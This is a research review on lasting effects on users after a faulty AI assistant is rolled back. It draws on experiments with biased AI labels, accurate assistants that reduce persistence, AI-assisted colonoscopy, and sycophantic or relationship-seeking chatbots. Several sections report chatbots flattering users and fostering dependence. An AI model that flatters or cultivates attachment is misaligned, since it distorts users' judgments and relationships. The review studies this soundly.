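People who use an assistant learn about the subject they use it for, as well as about the assistant. For example, a teacher who has a chatbot grade essays sees hundreds of its judgments about what makes an essay good and may come to share them. If those judgments were biased, restoring an earlier version of the chatbot doesn't by itself correct the teacher's standards.

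Psychologists have studied this by giving people an assistant with a built-in bias, then taking it away and having them carry on alone. Other researchers have taken away assistants that worked well, to see whether people had lost skill or patience. Both kinds of study remove the assistant, but a rollback restores an earlier version.

### An AI that misread one kind of sample

In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants looked for an invented disease in pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that samples with more dark cells were positive and samples with more light cells were negative, and the other half learned the opposite rule. The share of dark cells ranged from 80% down to 20%. Participants had to sort at least five of six practice samples correctly before they could start.

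A simulated AI placed the label "positive" or "negative" above each picture. It was right on 50 of the 60 pictures (83%). In the other ten, 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. These pictures were negative, but the AI labeled them all positive.

People could see the mistake by looking at the picture. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students sorted the samples with or without the AI. Those with it misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

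In the second experiment, after sorting the 60 pictures, all 199 participants sorted another 25 without the AI, including five new 40/60 samples.

| Group | Errors on 40/60 samples, first phase | Errors on 40/60 samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |

The AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while people were using it and by 13 points after it had gone:

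share of the effect that remained = (18 − 5) / (35 − 6) = 45%

The 45% compares the second phase with the average of the first. Errors increased during the first phase, while people were using the AI, so less than 45% of its effect at the end of that phase remained. Individuals also differed widely. The standard deviation around the 18% was 31 percentage points, which suggests that many people made no errors and a minority got most of these samples wrong.

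In the third experiment, 197 people sorted 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was switched off, a drop that was not significant. The others had a 7% error rate working alone, before they used the AI. Relative to that rate, 87% of the increase in errors remained after the AI was switched off, although this comparison is weaker because no group worked alone throughout.

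On-screen messages told participants when the AI was off, so they weren't waiting for its advice. When asked at the end, 80.7% said they had noticed the AI make mistakes, compared with 58% of the AI group in the second experiment. But some may have noticed only late in the task, and noticing that an AI is sometimes wrong is easier than working out where it goes wrong. The AI misread one picture in four in this experiment, up from one in six, which could explain both why more people noticed its mistakes and why more of the effect remained.

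Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's bias, as Vicente and Matute had expected it would. The error rate in the group that did so rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was switched on. The skills that long-standing chatbot users acquired before a faulty update may therefore do little to protect them from it.

### Copying a label or learning a rule

Participants also saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the second phase of the second experiment and in the third experiment's phase without the AI. The instructions gave no answer for these samples, and the AI had never labeled one. People who had used the AI classified more of them in the direction of its bias than people who had not, averaging 2.9 of the five against 2.2 in the second experiment and 3.7 against 2.7 in the third.

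This would happen if people had picked up a looser rule, "positive if at least 40% of the cells are dark," which fits all of the AI's labels. They would then misclassify the 40/60 samples and also call the evenly mixed ones positive.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. People who had been reading labels instead of studying the pictures may have needed time to return to slower, more careful work, or they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. Vicente and Matute point out that if people had been slowly returning to careful work, their errors should have declined as they continued alone, but in the third experiment the errors did not decline significantly. The errors also spread to evenly mixed samples, which points to learning as well.

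Participants' error rates also support learning, rather than carelessness, as the explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells are as close to the boundary as those with 40%, so carelessness should have caused mistakes on both kinds. But people who had used the AI got only 1 to 2% of the 60% samples wrong afterward.

Copying probably still accounts for part of the effect in the second experiment, where the error rate halved as soon as the labels were gone. This matters for a rollback because people who only copy a faulty assistant stop making its errors when it does, while people who have learned a rule from it keep applying that rule until something contradicts it. Nothing in the second phase contradicted the rule, because participants never found out whether they were right. Vicente and Matute also didn't tell them which samples the AI had misread, though they later tested warnings in 2026.

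### Judgments that drift toward the AI's

People can absorb an AI's bias even if they always answer before seeing its advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained on human answers skewed slightly toward sad. It exaggerated the skew, calling 65% of the sets sad.

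Fifty participants first completed 150 rounds alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The share of sets they called sad before seeing the AI's answer averaged 56.3% over these rounds and reached 61.4% in the last 50. By then they had taken on about three-quarters of the AI's bias.

The drift was slow. In the first 50 rounds with the AI, participants called 50.7% of the sets sad, hardly more than before. A person who asks a faulty chatbot for a few opinions over four days might therefore be influenced little, but a teacher who uses it to grade essays all week could easily see 300 judgments.

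Participants who saw other people's answers in place of the AI's did not drift. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but how the answers were labeled also mattered. When the researchers labeled the AI's answers as another person's, participants reached only 55.3% in the last 50 rounds.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in varying order: one that was always accurate, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that was equally far off on average but in either direction. Participants' own estimates were too high by an average of 0.6 points at the start and 2.7 points while they worked with the biased algorithm. The erratic algorithm did not measurably bias them. Users may thus pick up a consistent fault, like flattery, more easily than scattered errors, like invented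 facts. Research on industrial automation finds that consistent faults also tend to damage trust less, so users may have little reason to resist them.

Participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, even though both had changed their judgments equally. If a company asked users after a rollback whether the faulty version had affected their judgment, their answers might therefore understate its influence.

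The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A restored chatbot could gradually correct the errors people learned from the faulty version in the same way. About half the participants used the accurate algorithm at some point after the biased one, a sequence that resembles a repair. The average overestimate with the accurate algorithm was 1.3 points, not significantly above the starting level. This is consistent with a quick recovery, but the average includes people who had not yet used the biased algorithm, so it could hide some remaining bias in those who had.

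Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, viewed some of the generated pictures, and then made the same kind of choice. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants made the second round of choices right after viewing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long any of these biases last.

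### Giving up sooner after accurate help

An assistant that makes no mistakes can also change people. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The study took about 13 minutes.

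On those three problems, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence.

The 17-point gap in solved problems is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass by asking GPT-5. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group.

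The second experiment gave everyone a short test before anyone had help, which made exclusions similar in both groups, at about 12 and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar, with solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen. Among the remaining 585 people, those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, a statistically significant difference of 6 percentage points. The GPT-5 group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

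In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, participants had help with only five questions. Afterward, they answered 76% of questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Both differences were significant, so the evidence for reduced persistence is stronger here than in the better-controlled fraction experiment.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use GPT-5, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

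Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and more tiring after people have gotten answers in seconds. Users may also miss the chance to discover what they can do alone. Both explanations would apply to a chatbot that works as intended. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found signs of recovery between uses. It included three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

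Discussing a news item with the chatbot raised participants' accuracy at telling real news from fake by 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items alone right afterward, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They missed more of the fake items but recognized real ones just as well as before.

The judgments at the start of each session are better evidence of lasting effects, because participants made them two weeks after last using the chatbot. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues infer that people recovered somewhat between sessions, and that dependence or tiredness right after using the chatbot explains part of the larger decline.

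The study had no group that did the sessions without the chatbot, so boredom or harder news items could have contributed to either decline. The analysis also included only 67 of the 105 people recruited; the rest dropped out or failed attention checks. The study's evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. It shows no sign of a lasting gain either, even though participants spent three sessions hearing good arguments about what was fake.

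### Separating an assistant's errors from its help

Many faulty chatbots are both helpful and wrong, and a classroom experiment lets us roughly separate the two effects. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam without help.

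The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice in one of three ways. Some had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The rest had only their books and notes.

| Practiced with | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
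|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Students might have done worse on the exam because it had taught them wrong methods, or because it had done their practice for them.

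Each exam problem resembled a practice problem, so the researchers could check whether the assistant's errors carried over. Relative to students who had only books, students using GPT Base scored an estimated 45 percentage points lower on practice problems it always got logically wrong than on those it never did. On the matching exam problems, the difference was 3 points, well within the margin of error. For arithmetic errors, the exam difference was somewhat larger, at 10 points, but that estimate was also uncertain.

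These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the exam loss came from the errors. GPT Base made logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%:

exam loss = 3.5 + (2.9 × 0.42) + (9.9 × 0.08) ≈ 5.5 points out of 100

The estimated loss from an assistant that never erred is 3.5 points, almost two-thirds of the total. All three estimates have wide margins of error, so this split is rough. It is consistent with Bastani and colleagues' view that the main problem was students using GPT Base as a crutch. The students did not think they had learned less.

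The errors in the tissue experiments carried over far more than GPT Base's did. One likely reason is that the simulated AI always made the same mistake, which people could learn as a rule, whereas GPT Base made different mistakes on different problems. The students also had their books and had just watched a teacher solve an example. Users of a faulty chatbot may likewise be better protected if they have another source to compare it with.

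### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Some of the most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

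The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change. The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, longer-term trends or other differences between patients could also explain the result. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

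The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, so the study measured their unaided skill during a period of regular use. A Norwegian trial went further and took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The examinations in the last phase took place on average four to six months after those with AI. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

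| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may disappear after doctors stop using the AI. This is plausible, but the trial doesn't rule out a substantial lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

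Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up over three years after such a system came into use. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that over so long a period, doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to the AI. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors may lose some detection skill in the short term, but probably not permanently.

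### Counting only the extra loss

A rollback can undo, at most, the effects that the faulty version added. If the normal version also makes people less able to work alone, some of that loss would have occurred without the fault. The residual effect includes only the extra loss, because it compares exposed users with people who had the normal version throughout. Most of these experiments instead compared users with people who had no AI.

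In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people without AI solved 77% of the final problems, and people with an accurate assistant solved 71%. Suppose a third group had used a faulty version for a few days before the rollback and then solved 69%. They would score 8 points lower than the group without AI, but only 2 of those points would be due to the fault.

A faulty update can also make users lose less skill than they otherwise would. When an instruction made Claude Code worse at programming for four days, its users may have had to write and repair more code themselves, which would have been annoying but given them practice. By contrast, an update that made a chatbot more likely to give complete answers could reduce users' practice even if every answer was correct.

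The school experiment comes close to measuring such a case, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model with different instructions. Suppose a faulty update replaced GPT Tutor's instructions with GPT Base's. Based on Bastani and colleagues' results, students who practiced with the faulty version would score about 5 points out of 100 lower on the exam than students who had kept GPT Tutor. Restoring the old instructions would prevent the same loss in the next lesson, but students would have to restudy the affected lesson to make up what they had lost.

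A student who never learned a method will not learn it just by giving up the chatbot, whereas an experienced doctor who has become less attentive may recover after a few weeks without AI. A rollback after four days limits both kinds of loss because only a limited number of lessons or examinations take place in that time. It protects less against a simple wrong rule, which participants in the tissue experiments learned in a single session.

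### Restoring the assistant instead of removing it

Participants in the tissue experiments had to continue without an assistant, but users still have one after a rollback. If Vicente and Matute had restored a correct version, it would have labeled every 40/60 sample negative. People who had only copied the labels would have stopped making errors at once. People who had learned the looser rule would have seen it contradicted each time such a sample came up, and some would probably have corrected themselves. Experiments that remove the assistant may therefore overstate how long a wrong rule lasts after a rollback.

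But people who trust what they have learned could also think the correct label is a mistake. Users judge an assistant's accuracy by their own beliefs, so a fault that has changed those beliefs can make the repaired version look worse than the faulty one. For example, a user who has absorbed a flattering chatbot's standards may find a fair 6 out of 10 from the restored version too harsh and trust it less as a result.

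The tissue task could show which reaction is more common. After the phase with the biased AI, researchers could give half the participants a version that labels every sample correctly and have the other half work alone. A third group would use the accurate version from the start. Everyone would then sort a final set alone, immediately and again a week later. The share of correct labels that people reject would show whether the old rule had made them distrust the restored version, and the final sets would show whether they still followed the rule.

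The week's delay matters because the experiments with biased assistants tested people within the same session. Rani and colleagues tested people after two weeks, and Pedersen and colleagues after several months, but both were measuring skills after people had used helpful assistants. A skill can return with practice, whereas a wrong standard might become more settled each time someone applies it without being corrected, or it might fade as they see other people's judgments. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to show which happens.

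Even a lasting change in users could go unnoticed while the restored assistant does the work. A teacher who had adopted a biased chatbot's standards might notice the change only when grading an exam by hand, and might not notice it at all when the restored chatbot overrates an essay.

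## Multi-week trials of flattering and relationship-seeking chatbots

The biased assistants in the tissue and face experiments made errors about things people could see for themselves. Chatbots that flatter users or act like their friends influence them on questions they can't settle by looking, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. Researchers have tested such chatbots in single conversations and in trials of up to four weeks.

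### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version that approved of what they had done, and half used one that disapproved. Compared with the disapproval group, people in the approval group rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

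In two further experiments, 1,605 people read advice about an imagined conflict, and the effects on their judgment were larger. One experiment attributed the same advice to a person for some participants and to an AI for others. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Users who distrust a chatbot after a bad update may therefore still have absorbed its opinions.

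Cheng and colleagues measured these effects right after the exchange, so their experiments don't show whether people felt equally justified the next day. But by then someone might already have sent an angry message or ended a friendship. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

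The 25% difference probably overstates the effect of a flattering update. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and their disapproving one must have made some people feel more at fault. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people who had one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

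*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a more sycophantic chatbot with its ordinary version, which is the relevant comparison for a rollback. The experiment covered about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to save or share. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot mostly offered arguments for the user's side, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less, leaving their choices about as far apart as without any AI. In this experiment, the extra flattery removed the benefit of ordinary advice but did not push people to extremes. Participants decided right after the chat, so here too we don't know how long the influence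 lasted.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it could do harm. All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

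Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. They generally preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Relative to how much people varied, this is a small effect:

d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation = 0.19

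If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic-chatbot group would lean more toward AI than a random person from the neutral-chatbot group 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect.

Besides changing how people felt about asking it for advice, the sycophantic chatbot left them less satisfied with their real-life social contact, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. The groups also did not differ reliably in intellectual humility, mood or how favorably people compared themselves with the average person.

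Ibrahim and colleagues ran the final survey at the end of the three weeks and report no later follow-up. There is some reason to expect the preference for AI advice to fade after a rollback. The question measuring it was about the particular chatbot each person had been using, and about 59% of the effect was statistically linked to feeling understood by that chatbot. If a restored version makes people feel less understood, they may be less inclined to consult it. Their satisfaction with friends and family might take longer to recover, because they could keep comparing those people with the chatbot they remember.

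### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

A chatbot can also encourage attachment by joking, claiming to have feelings, talking about itself and showing interest in the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this behavior in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal answers, the researchers derived a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes friendly answers more likely when added to the activations. They added it at one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B:

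steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how warm the model is. At 0 it behaves normally, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Users can't easily talk a steered model out of its manner, though they often can when its personality comes from a prompt. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a λ of 0.28.

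Warmth and sycophancy increased together. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at a λ of 1.5. The trial therefore provides evidence about flattery, although the vector also changed much else about the model.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed British policy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more.

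Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those who used relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average, and their sadness increased faster over the month. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a gradual growth in attachment. In that case, withdrawing a version people like could itself cause some of the distress, as it did for the #Keep4o users.

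Attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 rather than at the strongest dose. If flattery works similarly, the April update's extravagant praise may have put some users off, while the milder flattery of the version OpenAI restored could have kept them more attached. Giving the model a memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT's memory feature.

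At the end of the last session, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% accepted. The share who accepted did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions as a whole. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version made no discernible difference to loneliness, depression or general well-being.

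### One conversation, surveyed a month later

The four-week trial ended with these exit measures, so it doesn't show whether participants still missed the AI the following week. But Kirk and colleagues also ran a single-session trial with 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool. Each person used one of the five versions and answered another survey about a month later, with no sessions in between, so this trial comes close to testing whether effects fade after use stops.

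| Difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI, on scales of 0 to 100 | Four weeks of use, measured at the last session | One session, measured a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |

The single session also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health a month later. One conversation with an unusually warm chatbot therefore seems to have little lasting effect on most people.

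The researchers did not ask these people about companionship or consciousness right after the session, so the results don't show whether an effect faded or never existed. The sample size and reported p-value suggest a margin of error of 3 to 4 points for the intention to seek companionship, so a lasting effect of 4 points remains possible. The two columns are only roughly comparable because people were not randomly assigned to one session or four weeks.

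*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about a breakup produced a sustained reduction in distress, with the main measurement taken seven days later. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so some of the benefit may have come from having a conversation at all. If a helpful change in how someone sees a breakup can last a week, a harmful change caused by a faulty chatbot might too.

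The best evidence on what happens after a longer change ends comes from an experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Two weeks after they resumed using AI, they felt more competent and autonomous than the comparison group, although neither difference had been significant when the abstinence ended. A follow-up can therefore find effects that a survey on the last day misses. But while they reported using AI less, the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

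### What four days could do

Someone who discussed a personal matter with the April update every day for four days had as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had in one week. We can use their results to estimate how far this would have shifted the person's preference toward AI advice:

if the effect builds up evenly: 0.37 × 4/12 = 0.12 points out of 7

if the full effect appears in the first week: 0.37 points out of 7

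Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift emerged early and persisted, which supports the higher figure. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also found effects within the first week of a four-week study, and its participants' earlier experience with AI companions strongly affected how they perceived a new, generic chatbot. If the effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial built up evenly, the effect on intention to seek AI companionship would be about 1 point out of 100 after four days (5.8 × 4/20).

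These figures are from the last day of exposure, and the effect left after a rollback would probably be smaller. The trials compared sycophantic or warm chatbots with neutral or cold ones, whereas the version that OpenAI restored still flattered people somewhat. Some of the effect would also fade, though no trial has measured how fast. If a third remained after a few weeks, as happened with the reduction in smartphone use after the payments stopped, the preference for AI advice would still be 0.04 to 0.12 points higher.

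A company would need about 4,000 exposed users and 4,000 unexposed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger of these effects, and about 35,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one. Ibrahim and colleagues had roughly 340 people in each group, so they could easily have missed such an effect even if they had followed participants up. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would have enough people for either comparison.

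The topic of conversation matters as well as its length. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that five minutes of emotional support from an AI made people more willing to choose AI again, even if they had wanted to talk to a human. The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI only when the conversations turned personal. The last measurement was on day 28, so this study had no follow-up after exposure either.

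Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people who discussed emotional topics scored 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while the warmth of the model made a difference of only 3 points. Users who asked the April update for recipes or help with spreadsheets were therefore probably affected much less than those who confided in it.

The trials provide little evidence about people who have confided in a chatbot for months or years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Of the 439 who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots. This group cannot reliably show whether well-being recovers after stopping, since they chose to stop, possibly because their lives had already improved.

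### How a small average can hide severe harm

An average difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction with social contact could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that 6% of people lost three points on a seven-point scale and the rest did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects on their main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice. This makes a large vulnerable group with one of these traits less likely, but it doesn't rule out severe effects on a few people who share some other trait, or no obvious one.

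Kirk and colleagues tracked each participant's enjoyment of the AI and sadness at parting from it over the month. For 23% of participants, enjoyment fell while sadness rose, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one additional case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version produced one additional case for every 11 people, compared with discussing policy with a relationship-avoiding version.

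These cases are not addictions, since the classification includes anyone whose enjoyment fell and whose sadness rose, even slightly, and many of the cases occurred with cold versions of the AI too. Of all participants, 45% came to enjoy the AI more and also grew sadder at parting from it, while 18% declined on both measures.

The trials are far too small to detect rare crises. If a flattering update caused a crisis in one of every 10,000 users, it would cause 50,000 among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A trial group of 340 people would have only a 3% chance of including at least one. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants a button for reporting harm, and Ibrahim and colleagues ended each conversation after 20 turns at most. These precautions are sensible, but the turn limit excludes the very long conversations in which OpenAI has said its safeguards can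 weaken.

The trials are compatible with the crises described in news reports and lawsuits, but they provide no evidence that the April update caused them. Given the trials' results, four days of flattery is unlikely to have caused large, lasting changes in most users.

### How people receive a less agreeable model

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. Of the three, 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, rather than that its advice was the most useful.

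Users of a restored version may therefore miss the faulty one, but other experiments suggest that this depends on how much the restored version's manner differs from an ordinary chatbot's. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to discuss policy or get feedback on an email from one of four versions of a chatbot. People found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed small differences.

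Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are consistent with the 54.6% if people like a fair amount of agreement but gain little from more. Ordinary chatbots already agree with users a lot, so returning to one would disappoint fewer people than switching to a strictly neutral model.

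However, users in OpenAI's test preferred the April update to the version it replaced. They asked their own questions, and the update may also have included other improvements they liked. Conlon and Schwardmann studied mostly economic decisions, for which people may want information more than sympathy. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a quarrel may miss the flattery more.

Even then, the disappointment may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the relationship-avoiding versions as more engaging over time, by about 0.2 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month. But none of these participants had switched from a warm version to a cold one, and people who have lost a warm chatbot may judge its replacement more harshly.

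*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved, then stopped using it.

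## Experiments on warnings and corrections

A company that rolls back a model can also tell users what was wrong with it. Someone who had saved an instruction to counter the model's flattery could then delete it, and a teacher who had picked up a biased chatbot's grading standards could reconsider them. Psychologists have long asked whether such explanations work, because they often mislead participants in experiments and then have to correct the false impression.

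### False feedback and debriefing

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants did an unfamiliar task that involved telling items apart. The researchers then gave them false feedback, choosing at random who would be told they had succeeded and who would be told they had failed. Afterward, the researchers debriefed the participants, explaining that the feedback had been false and randomly assigned.

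Participants who accepted the explanation had no reason left to treat the feedback as evidence of their ability. Yet participants' views of their performance and ability still leaned toward the initial feedback, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants, so wanting to feel good about oneself can't fully explain the effect.

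Some participants in the second experiment got a fuller "process" debriefing, in which the researchers also discussed belief perseverance. Ross and colleagues found that this generally eliminated the mistaken self-assessments.

One reason people keep discredited beliefs is that they have found explanations for them. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain the link in writing. Participants still held the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, and the explanations seem to have helped sustain it. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers might make good firefighters still has that argument after the cases are discredited.

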